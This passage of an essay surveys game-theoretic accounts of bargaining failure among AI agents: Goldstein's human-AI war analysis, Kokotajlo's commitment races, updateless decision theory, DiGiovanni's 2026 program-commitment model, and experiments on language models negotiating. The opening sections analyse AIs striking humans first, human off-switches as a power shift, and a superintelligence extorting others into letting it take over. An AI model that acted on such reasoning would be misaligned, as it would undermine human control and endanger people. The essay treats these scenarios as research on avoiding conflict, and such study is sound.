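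The chance of victory would be hard to estimate. A score on a test of AI abilities doesn't translate into odds of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI, and the fighting might be mostly digital. But uncertainty alone doesn't eliminate the bargaining range, because two uncertain sides could still arrive at the same estimate. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and many people may refuse to believe an AI could be a serious opponent. Bluffs would also be harder to detect when so little is known about what AIs can do.

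His argument about promises is stronger, because it works even when both sides agree on the odds. If AIs keep improving, humans are in the position of Ben in the two-year example. They could expect any agreement to get worse for them as the AIs gained power, so they might attack early, and the AIs, expecting this, might strike first. Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power, either toward the AIs by letting them improve themselves or toward humans by giving them a reliable off-switch. Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and measuring them better, which would address both power shifts and disagreements about the odds.

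He also considers whether the two sides could keep a war limited once it had started. In his example, each gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what the other does. Fearon had dismissed games of this kind as an explanation for war between states, because both sides prefer the same outcome and could talk to each other.

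That seems right if the parties only have to choose whether to show restraint, but they also have to agree on where the limits are. Human armies have used borders, coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians as limits, which usually protect something on both sides. AIs may have no territory or civilians of their own, and their data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating new limits by reviving the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" for acts of war, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster.

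## Racing to commit before thinking, 2019–2026

The argument from commitment assumes that both parties can think without limit before they bind themselves. Real agents have to decide when to stop thinking, and they may have a reason to do so far too early. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies risks from advanced AI, described a contest in which each party gains by committing before it has learned much about the other. The two can make incompatible commitments that neither would have made after more thought.

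### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo had in mind agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. He called such agents both cowards and bullies. Suppose Ann and Ben are both like this. If Ann learns that Ben has bound himself to take $7 of the $10, she settles for $3, because she doesn't care that he created the situation on purpose. But if she thinks Ben would give in, she will demand $7 herself.

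Concern for reputation often keeps these agents from giving in to threats. For example, a child of this type won't hand over lunch money if that would bring the bully back tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does. So Ann and Ben each want to commit before learning what the other has done.

They cut their thinking short for the same reason. Suppose that a $7 demand made without thought is a blunder half the time, leaving both with nothing, and that a day of thought rules blunders out. If both think for a day and then split evenly, they get $5 each. But if Ann expects Ben to finish thinking first and bind himself to $7, she expects only $3 from waiting. She would get $3.50 on average by binding herself at once, so she does that. Ben can reason the same way, and if both bind themselves at once,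 they get nothing.

One commenter objected that an agent who can truly bind itself should be far more hesitant to commit than a human, because it gives up the chance to respond to anything it learns later. Kokotajlo replied that each agent weighs this loss but still commits earlier than would be best for everyone.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can also commit themselves to conflict. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into war.

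Kokotajlo didn't claim that such disasters are the likely outcome, and in later comments he said he expected AIs to handle these situations better than people. But he warned against assuming that threats and costly fights will be as rare among AIs as they are among people today. An AI could make a lifelong vow just by changing its code, and others could check it more easily than a person's vow. Leskelä's survey gives reason to doubt that a neural network's vows would be that easy to check. If they aren't, there is less to gain from racing, but the argument from commitment also loses one of its premises.

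### Earlier in reasoning

"Earlier" here refers to the order in which choices depend on each other, which writers on the subject call logical time. Suppose that on Monday Ann predicts what Ben will commit to on Friday, and lowers her demand to fit. Ben's commitment is earlier in logical time, even though he makes it later, because Ann's choice takes it as given.

Agents can therefore race without communicating, as long as they can simulate or reason about each other. Kokotajlo thought the problem might be especially dangerous in that setting, because an agent can't bluff when others are reading its thoughts.

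Thinking can also put an agent at a disadvantage. If Ann works out that Ben will insist on $7 whatever she does, she gives in. A simpler agent that couldn't model Ben might have held out for $5, and if Ben had foreseen that, he would have asked for less. The better thinker can therefore be easier to exploit, whereas in the argument from commitment, unlimited thought lets the parties foresee a peaceful result.

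Another commenter pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In Chicken, a driver whose rival plans to throw out the steering wheel can respond by wearing a blindfold. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is much like a commitment, since the driver has decided to act on existing guesses and hopes the other will notice and adapt. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each guesses that the other will swerve.

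### Would wise agents race?

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a related problem in 1984, in which people can see each other's dispositions. Someone known always to carry out threats can extort almost anything, and the best defense is to become someone who always ignores threats, because nobody would gain by threatening such a person. In Parfit's story, the person making threats forgets that the other has changed in this way and threatens to blow up the island they share unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores the threat, he carries it out, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but was irrational to act on it. Either disposition works only on someone who takes it into account in time, so agents might race to acquire one.

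Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. He would respond with his refusal rule, under which a greedy demand earns no more on average than a fair one. Committing earlier wouldn't help the other party, because his response doesn't depend on when they committed.

That removes the profit from early greed only if the greedy party expects such refusals from nearly everyone. As in the ultimatum game, a few people who give in can make greed profitable. If people like Ben accept 70 percent of binding demands for $7, Ann gains by making one when more than about 5 percent of the people she could meet would always accept. Ben can refuse more often, but each refusal costs him the $3 he could have had.

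Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning, which he didn't count as consequentialist in his narrow sense. But he worried about the AIs people will actually build. Experts asked to define rationality tend to offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium. An AI built on these ideas, or one that picked them up early in its development, might already be in a race to commit by the time it could improve on them. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that are already wise, so it doesn't remove this worry.

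Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was unsure that a solution exists even for ideal agents. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and he and others had got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that clever agents would try to win the races, or would mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to resolve one structural problem, and said he had only described properties that a solution would need.

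DiGiovanni objected that a refusal to be exploited deters only exploiters who adapt to it. A would-be exploiter can reason that she too will lose bargaining power if she compromises whenever others stand firm. She may then adopt an equally rigid policy and avoid revising her beliefs about how many people refuse, because doing so could weaken her position. Kokotajlo replied that an agent who never gives in can't be exploited, because nobody profits from threatening it, but he accepted that it could still suffer badly. DiGiovanni thought such policies would probably be rare, since only an agent with little to lose would take the risk.

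Another commenter described the symmetry more exactly. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben punishes Ann for departing from his standard of fairness. Ann could adopt a rule of punishing Ben for departing from hers, which would give him a reason to change his standard. Either rule makes sense for someone who expects the other to adapt. Yudkowsky answered that capable agents wouldn't compete to reason at a higher level than each other, and that he would refuse anything below $9 from an opponent who did. But as the commenter noted, refusing also costs the refuser money.

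Experience with people gives some grounds for optimism. Kokotajlo noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to develop norms and institutions too, and to inherit some resistance to exploitation from their history. Dai was less confident, because people often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. A superintelligent exploiter could also take far more than a human one, who has to keep victims alive and working. It could demand that its victims build an AI that serves its goals and let it take over. The kidnapping example suggests that an institution can protect individuals who would give in to threats, but two superintelligences may have no government above them.

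### Updatelessness depends on the starting point

An agent that never adapts to a rival's commitment can't be steered by it. Updatelessness seems to provide this protection without a rush to sign contracts. In the standard illustration, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask Ann for $100. If it lands tails, they pay her $1,000 only if they predict she would have paid on heads. Once Ann sees heads, paying gets her nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless Ann pays.

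*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) applied the idea to Chicken. With Ann and Ben as the players, Ben moves first and can predict Ann perfectly. Ann gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she responds to his move, she will swerve when he drives on, so he drives on and she gets −1. If her policy is to drive on whatever he does, he foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0.

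Suppose there is a probability c that Ben is "crazy" and drives straight no matter what he predicts. A policy of always driving straight is then worth −10c to Ann. Swerving whenever he drives straight is worth −1, whether or not he is crazy. So she should be willing to swerve if c is above 10 percent. An updateless Ann uses the value of c that she started with. If that was 5 percent, she will drive straight even when she can see that Ben won't swerve.

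In 2024 Martín Soto argued that this dependence on starting beliefs, or priors, prevents updatelessness from ending commitment races. If Ann and Ben each start confident that the other will yield, both adopt a policy of driving on, and they crash. Functional decision theory has the same limitation, because it also needs a prior about how one agent's choices affect another's. Abram Demski, who worked with Soto on these theories, described two updateless agents as racing to make the least informed decision.

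A rival can still influence an agent that learns everything first and decides afterwards which information to use, because that decision depends on everything the agent has learned. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent wouldn't be using the information at all.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that updateless agents would be afraid of information. As he understands updatelessness, an agent can learn anything it likes, since it will respond in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as deciding in advance which of an agent's actions should depend on which information. An agent makes that decision using its prior, so agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's point shows that information needn't hurt an updateless agent as judged by its own prior, but two such agents may still have incompatible policies.

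Greater intelligence does not obviously solve the problem either. Soto compared the situation to the board game Go, where a program that improves has a better chance against a human but not against a copy of itself. Smarter agents can likewise find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. He personally judged it less likely than not that most superintelligences would easily reach efficient outcomes without falling into races. He was also unsure which agents competition would favor, since agents that never adapt risk disastrous fights and those that always adapt may lose most of their resources to exploiters.

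One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent would revise its policy in response to its own reasoning but not to what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that other agents might not accept the same restraint if they could gain by ignoring it.

### Revising a commitment after a new idea

A prior can also omit a possibility. Suppose it never occurred to Ann that Ben might be crazy. She has decided to drive on regardless, expecting him to swerve, and then she sees him drive on. Macé and colleagues call her closed-minded if she sticks to her plan. An open-minded Ann asks what probability she should have given this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If she thinks it should have been 50 percent, always driving on was worth −5 and being willing to swerve was worth −1,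 so she swerves.

But a Ben who isn't crazy can predict this too. He drives on to make her think he might be crazy, and she swerves, although he would have swerved for a closed-minded Ann. Ann could refuse any revision to her plans that would let someone exploit her this way, but she would then crash whenever Ben really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid both problems. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, because it does best on average according to the beliefs Ann now thinks she should have had.

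Demski has continued to develop the approach. In his 2026 summary, also titled *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he explains that ordinary updateless decision theory in some sense doesn't learn. In an example he gave in 2024, the person with the coin comes back every week, asks Ann for another $100, and explains that the request still concerns the original toss. Her prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so if she was right to pay the first time, by the same calculation she should pay every week.

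Open-mindedness can repair a commitment that rested on an oversight, but Soto argued that it doesn't remove the conflict between learning and holding firm. Agents still need some way to set their priors, and two open-minded agents may set them differently. An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded, for example because others can predict a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a better commitment.

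### Slowing the race

Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could keep thinking about most things but put off thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to until it had found a bargaining strategy with good properties. But it is hard to know which thoughts are safe. As Soto pointed out, an AI learns something about how an opponent will play even from basic reasoning about the incentives in a game.

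DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining includes a version of this delay. Suppose Ann wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet bind herself to it. In the meantime, Ben might commit to a high demand, hoping she will adapt. She can discourage him by making sure she doesn't learn of his commitments until her program is ready. But if Ben does the same, neither can influence the other, and both may commit to demands that are too high.

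Ann could also commit now to a procedure and leave the details for later. One commenter suggested that she promise to agree with any agent she meets on a description of their situation, and then to apply a bargaining solution such as Nash's. This protects her from facts she doesn't know yet, but she and Ben still have to choose the same solution. Another proposal was to attach exceptions, such as "unless I meet an agent who has committed to X". Kokotajlo replied that finding the right exceptions takes a lot of thought. While looking for them, Ann may realize that some agents will threaten her whatever she does, and if she makes an exception for those agents, she has given in.

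Superrationality might also slow the race. A contributor to a 2009 discussion observed that an agent's decision to think less may be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same. In the example where hasty demands fail half the time, suppose Ann believes Ben will make the same choice as she does with probability q, and the opposite choice otherwise. Rushing gets her nothing if he rushes too and $3.50 if he thinks. Thinking gets her $5 if he thinks too and $1.50 if he rushes. Thinking is better whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. The argument applies only if Ann has reason to believe that Ben's choice is linked to hers.

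A protocol called Boomerang builds the delay into the commitments. Each commitment remains provisional for a fixed time, such as one minute. Before that time is up, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel it, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so nobody can make it credible ahead of time. One party's decision can depend on another's only if the other party's deadline comes first.

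In the proposal's version of Chicken, both drivers get −100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Suppose Ann commits to driving on, and a second later Ben does the same without having seen her commitment. If both commitments were irrevocable, Ann and Ben would crash. Under the protocol, Ben can submit a decision to cancel his commitment if Ann keeps hers. Her deadline comes first, so she can't do the same. She keeps her commitment and he swerves. Under a further rule, Ben can promise that if Ann cancels, he will also stop, pay her 1 and declare her the braver driver, and she can make her cancellation depend on his promise. Both then do better, with Ann getting 11 and Ben −1.

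The protocol could prevent crashes between parties who both use it, but it still rewards whoever commits first. Ben could also refuse to cancel in the hope of scaring Ann into cancelling. The protocol requires a trusted system that records when people make commitments and forbids irrevocable ones. Ann could get around that system by committing elsewhere, or by handing her decision to an agent known to be reliable. The system also records clock time, so it helps little when one party has already adapted to a prediction of what the other will do.

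Delay can also rule out bargains that are possible only while both sides are uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of two great powers that each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units, so both would much rather agree now to take 5,000 each. Once one power is more than about 92 percent likely to win, it will no longer accept an even split. Forethought acknowledges that such a deal would be very hard to enforce and that rash agreements could do great harm. But the example shows that early commitment can be valuable when the parties commit together to an agreed split, rather than each binding itself to a demand.

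### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) don't need to hurry. According to the paper, Ann only has to commit before she simulates Ben and reads his commitment. Until then, she can think carefully about what he is likely to consider reasonable, as long as she doesn't think for so long that he lacks the computing power to simulate her. Each party then commits to a moderate demand and to a measured punishment if the demands overlap.

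Suppose Ann and Ben each ask for $5.10 of $10. Ann destroys anything Ben holds above $4.90, and then another 5 cents for every 10 cents by which she falls short of her demand. Ben does the same to her. They end up with $4.70 each, so a 20-cent overlap costs them 60 cents. The further punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, Ann could ask for $7 in the hope that Ben had asked for only $3, and she would lose nothing if he hadn't. But the losses grow quickly with the overlap. If both asked for $6, they would end up with only $2 each. The scheme therefore works only if the parties can guess each other's demands fairly well.

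The author soon became less confident. Ann might accidentally imagine Ben accurately enough for his commitment to influence her before she had made her own. A few days later, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. Ann could add an exception to her policy and yield to any rival who committed to an ultimatum before realizing she would make the exception. She does better by yielding to such rivals, and the exception can't have encouraged them, because they didn't know about it when they committed. But if agents generally reason this way, committing to an ultimatum without thinking becomes a winning move again. The author now claims only that the scheme might keep a slight overlap from turning into a disaster.

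A commenter defended the original conclusion by arguing, much as Yudkowsky does, that refusing an ultimatum from someone who can no longer back down punishes the earlier decision that led to it. Refusing a low offer from a machine built to make such offers does the same. The author thought this might be a better account than the original one, but it requires the person making the ultimatum to be influenced by how others will respond, even if those others are too complex to simulate. An agent that hasn't thought about them at all seems unable to be influenced in this way.

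DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that the idea of commitment races can be helpful but carries many associations, and that talk of who "moves first" can mislead. For example, responding to an offer to limit the damage from a clash harms Ben only if he has some reason to expect a worse deal as a result. Whether he does depends on the offer and on how Ann's program would treat someone who accepts it. Someone thinking in terms of who moves first might instead conclude that Ben should ignore all such offers, because responding would mean moving second.

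## Why capable agents might still make incompatible demands, 2021–2026

Suppose Ann and Ben have plenty of time to think, know each other's payoffs exactly, and can each adopt any binding policy and prove that they have done so. Fearon attributed wars between rational opponents mainly to hidden information and unreliable promises, and Ann and Ben face neither problem. They can still end up with nothing if they bind themselves to incompatible demands, even when both are trying to be fair.

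### Trained to different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) gives the hypothetical example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them, then release the systems without agreeing on how they should bargain. The companies might choose different but reasonable standards of fairness, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

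In their simplest example, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, Ann gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. Someone who wants the highest total will favor Bach, while someone who cares most about the worse-off player will favor Stravinsky. Tossing a coin to pick the concert gives Ann 3 and Ben 1.5 on average, which is both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

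If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, every standard that treats the players alike would select the coin toss. Such standards also rule out some outcomes in lopsided games. For example, none would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above 15 and 10. But several defensible outcomes often remain, and two agents that insist on different ones will make incompatible demands.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with small neural networks and even simpler learning agents. Two of their games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect colored coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the repeated concert game and a lopsided coin game. In the lopsided game, the players earn the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a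 coin alone.

Some agents learned to maximise a chosen standard, either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality, and to punish a partner who cheated. Others had no explicit standard and learned by considering how their behaviour would affect their partner's learning.

The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. These pairs typically cooperated in the first two games. In the concert game and the lopsided coin game, pairs that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that didn't share one did much worse.

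In the lopsided coin game, a score of 0 meant that cooperation failed completely, and 1 was the best possible result under one of the standards. Among the agents with explicit standards, pairs that shared one scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard, probably because each player insisted on the standard that favored itself in the pairing that scored 0.12 and on the standard that favored its partner in the pairing that scored 0.92.

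Some of these agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating, and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built flexible agents that could hold both standards. These agents switched when they noticed their partner following the other standard, and punished only real cheating. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player. In the concert game, only agents with no standard in common failed to coordinate.

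But flexibility can leave a player worse off. If Ann will go to either concert and Ben insists on Stravinsky, she gets 2 when she could have had 4. This gives her a reason to insist on Bach, which puts the players back in a game much like Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues showed that this tradeoff is hard to avoid. Suppose "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" are both equilibria, and Ann follows a policy from the first while Ben follows one from the second. However these policies handle the clash, Ann can't get more than 2. If she could, she would gain by switching to her policy when both were supposed to choose Stravinsky, so "always Stravinsky" wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Ben can't get more than 1. The best they can hope for is therefore 2 and 1, the same as under Armstrong's scheme of giving each side what the other thinks fair, and a policy that does better against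 strangers must give someone a reason to exploit it.

The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, so hidden preferences can't explain their failures. But they couldn't read each other's policies, as the argument from commitment assumes.

### Committing in stages

In DiGiovanni's model, published in June 2026, the two parties, Ann and Ben, can read each other's policies but have to decide when to do so. By the second of the model's two phases, the bargaining phase, each has committed to a program and knows the other's. Each program specifies a demand and what the party will do if there is no deal, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, Ann and Ben divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, both carry out their fallback plans.

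Most of the important decisions come in the pre-bargaining phase, when Ann and Ben can each make commitments at any time. A commitment can be partial. For example, Ann might commit only to accepting no less than half, to following a particular decision theory, or to letting a successor AI make her remaining decisions. Partial commitments let her fix some things early and leave the rest until she has learned more or found better ways to commit.

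She can also open or close information channels, which determine whether she learns of Ben's commitments. One such channel might be a server they both trust, where each registers any commitments they make.

DiGiovanni's players can commit gradually and at different times, whereas Tennenholtz's submitted complete programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither party has private information. He does not assume that the parties share a decision theory, have accurate beliefs about each other before they choose their programs, or reach a Nash equilibrium.

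DiGiovanni considers only two agents at a time, which leaves out reputation. Reputation could lower or raise demands, since an AI that expects to make many deals might want others to see it as reasonable or as someone who never gives in.

### Why Ben might choose without looking

DiGiovanni explains why Ben might not want to read Ann's program before he chooses his own, even though this seems like an easy way to avoid a clash. Ann can write her program to demand more if Ben looks at it before committing. If he looks, he is probably planning to adapt to what he finds, so a higher demand is likely to succeed. If her program can't detect whether he has looked, she can watch the server herself and lock in a high demand as soon as he looks.

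Suppose Ben thinks that Ann's program will demand $7 of the $10 if he looks first, leaving him $3. If he instead commits to $5 without looking, he gets $5 if her program demands $5 or less, and nothing otherwise. Committing without looking is better on average if he is more than 60 percent sure that her program will demand $5 or less.

Ann may lose by scaring Ben off this way. If he is 80 percent sure, committing blindly is worth $4 to him, so he would rather look if he knew that her program would then demand only $5.90. But he would have to find this out before looking at the program. If Ann expects him to respond to what she tells him about it, she has a reason to offer worse terms, so the same problem arises one step earlier.

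Ben could also commit blindly to a program that makes a high demand and lowers it if it clashes with Ann's. But Ann then has a reason to write a program that demands more from programs that back down.

The same considerations apply to Ann. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ben's program will accept $3 if hers refuses to take less than $7, and a 20 percent chance that it will insist on $5. A rigid demand for $7 is then worth

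0.8 × 7 = 5.6 dollars,

while a demand for $5 always succeeds and is worth $5. It seems even better to ask for $7 and settle for $5 if necessary, which would be worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 dollars if Ben's program responded in the same way. But a program that accepts $3 only when it has to can read Ann's program, see that hers will back down, and hold out for $5. If it always does this, her flexible program gets only $5. The rigid demand is better on average if Ben's program, when it is the kind that would accept $3, is more than 62.5 percent likely to hold out against a flexible one.

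If Ben has the same beliefs about Ann's program, both commit to a rigid demand for $7, and both get nothing. Each calculated correctly but was too confident that the other would give in. Each would have preferred demanding $5 to a rigid $7 if they had put the chance of the other giving in below 5/7, or about 71 percent, so a belief of 70 percent instead of 80 could have led to an even split.

Ann won't necessarily ask for less just because she realises Ben might be as greedy as she is. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he will accept $3, a 10 percent chance that he will insist on $5, and a 30 percent chance that he will insist on $7. Demanding $7 then earns her an average of $4.20, compared with $3.50 for demanding $5 and $3 for demanding $3. If Ben insists on $7, she fails whether she demands $5 or $7, so that possibility gives her no reason to prefer $5. She prefers $5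 to $7 only if Ben is more than 40 percent as likely to insist on $5 as to accept $3. A reputation for greed may therefore not discourage greed in others the way a reputation for refusing unfair offers can.

Sharing a whole decision procedure does not guarantee compatible demands either, because agents may still have different evidence when they choose their programs. DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods guarantees compatibility, not that clashes are inevitable or rational.

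### Would rational agents be in equilibrium?

When Ann and Ben both demand $7, they are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either would have done better by demanding $3. Much of bargaining theory rules out such outcomes by assuming equilibrium. DiGiovanni considers this a very strong assumption for AIs that can choose from a vast range of conditional commitments.

One defense of the assumption is that rational agents learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players meet repeatedly and each chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, they will eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium. This requires that their initial beliefs not rule out anything that could actually happen in the game.

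But Ann and Ben may have only one bargain to make, and they can't learn from it once their commitments are irrevocable. Their earlier, smaller dealings may also be a poor guide. And as the example of the server shows, Ben may not want to learn what Ann will do, because if he knew enough about her program to choose the best reply, he might end up in an equilibrium that favored her. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for equilibrium that takes this incentive not to learn into account.

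Another defense is that Ann can predict Ben's choice by putting herself in his position. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that this assumes Ben has only one rational choice. If Ben could rationally make any of several demands, Ann may guess wrong even though she and Ben are both rational.

In the example where both started out 80 percent sure that the other would give in, this kind of reasoning doesn't help. When Ann puts herself in Ben's position, she concludes that he will demand $7, so she should demand $3. If he reasons the same way, he will demand $3 too, so she should demand $7. Each further step reverses the answer. If both stop at the same step, they either clash or leave $4 unclaimed.

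The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri pointed out in 1995 that even common knowledge may not be enough for players to predict each other's choices. She found it implausible to assume that the players' beliefs about each other's strategies are also common knowledge. She added that even this assumption wouldn't guarantee correct expectations if those beliefs were inconsistent to begin with.

The argument from commitment makes the policies themselves common knowledge. But as in program games, Ann and Ben learn each other's policies too late to avoid this difficulty if they choose their own first.

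DiGiovanni prefers the approach of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that decisions involving other people require no special kind of rationality. From Ann's point of view, Ben's choices are "just facts about an uncertain world", like the weather. Predicting what she will do requires asking what she is likely to believe about him and why.

Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which economists use for players who are uncertain about each other, doesn't solve this problem. In such an equilibrium, Ann may not know whether Ben's army is strong or weak, but she knows what he would do in either case. Here she knows how strong his army is but not which program he has chosen.

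These objections are strongest for a single high-stakes bargain between strangers, and weaker when AIs deal with each other often or developers coordinate how their systems bargain. They don't show that clashes would be common, because Ann and Ben may well have beliefs that lead to compatible demands. But they do mean that the argument for peace can't simply assume equilibrium. Equilibrium never determined how to divide the $10, and without it there is no guarantee that the demands will be compatible.

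### Language models bargaining with each other

Researchers can observe what today's AI systems demand from each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to see how knowing more about each other's payoffs affected the outcome.

Their test most like Ann and Ben's slips of paper was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. In the main comparison, copies of one model filled all six roles. A fixed rule matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

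In one version, the models knew how the buyers ranked by how much they valued the item and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew the exact figures. The extra information reduced the share of the possible gains achieved from 94.6 to 64.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and from 98.9 to 91 percent for GPT-5.1.

The rule still matched buyers and sellers who could have traded profitably, but too often the buyer offered less than the seller asked. With exact figures, sellers in all ten models set higher markups over their costs, and buyers in nine offered less relative to their values. For example, if a seller with a cost of $20 learns that the buyer would pay up to $100, the seller might ask for $70 while the buyer offers $50. Demands could still be incompatible when both agents were copies of the same model. When Erdogan and colleagues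 paired different models, all six combinations they tried also did worse with exact figures.

Models did better when they could talk. In another test, one buyer and one seller exchanged offers, and the last message had to be an acceptance or a rejection. With exact figures and two messages, this is an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the gains on average when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they received it. With six messages, these figures were 74.5 and 32.6 percent. Several other models also reached much more even agreements when they had more messages.

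Grok 4.7 remained an exception. When its copies knew only that a profitable deal was possible, they agreed in 80 percent of six-message negotiations. When they knew the exact figures, they always agreed, but the split depended on who spoke first. Sellers got 98.7 percent of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4 percent when they spoke second.

GPT-5.1 seems to have found an advantage in making the last offer before the final decision. When it had exact figures, it used the fifth of six messages to make a new offer in 57 percent of negotiations, compared with 17 percent when it had less information. In about three quarters of these offers, it asked for a larger share than before.

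Exact information can still help models find good trades. When two models could exchange ten kinds of resource, nine of the ten models tested achieved higher total gains with exact figures than with rankings. In a simpler trading game, Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact figures to a separate copy of the model and told it to propose the trade with the highest total gains. For four models, total gains then came close to the maximum, although exact figures had made the same models do worse when they negotiated directly.

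High opening demands can work well if they aren't binding. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations among five older models, none of which knew the other side's limit. When a profitable deal was possible, the models reached one 86 to 98 percent of the time on average, depending on the model and its role.

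OpenAI's o3 was the most successful. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost on average and then came down faster than the others, which earned it 77 percent of the gains in the deals it made. It also reached agreement most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it kept only 24 percent of the gains and reached agreement least often. If o3 had bound itself to its opening price, it would have lost many of these deals.

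Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that aggressive bargaining can succeed even when others often reject the offers. They had groups of three trade colored chips over nine turns. Groups of specially written programs bargained this way and achieved between 74 and 80 percent of the possible gains. In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59 percent, and language models from 2024, which made generous offers that others usually accepted, achieved 62 percent. A rejected offer in this game only uses up a turn, whereas agents who make incompatible binding demands can lose everything.

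There is some evidence that models from different developers would settle on similar demands. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. When models from different developers divided a sum by naming demands, each model's demands averaged between 32 and 51 percent of the sum. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), a model claimed disks on a board without communicating with its partner, and both players were penalized for every disk they both claimed. Against choices recorded from people, the model did about as well as a cooperative player.

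But dividing a single sum has an obvious answer, and models differ much more in other games. Affonso found that their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and that a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size or ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. An AI therefore can't safely assume that a rival, or even its own successor, will behave as it does.

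These results are very weak evidence about superintelligence. Current models can negotiate well by human standards. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the leading models perform at the level of MBA students, based on more than 25,000 negotiations by language models and 167 sessions with people at a business school. But models don't necessarily reason as the theory assumes. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models started from extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation.

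The stakes in these bargaining experiments were also low, and the models could not publish binding programs before they met. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for specific bargaining failures, but *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* says it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones. A closer test of DiGiovanni's account would let models register binding programs that demand different splits, and record how often they choose to read the other side's program first.

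## Limiting the damage when demands clash, 2016–2026

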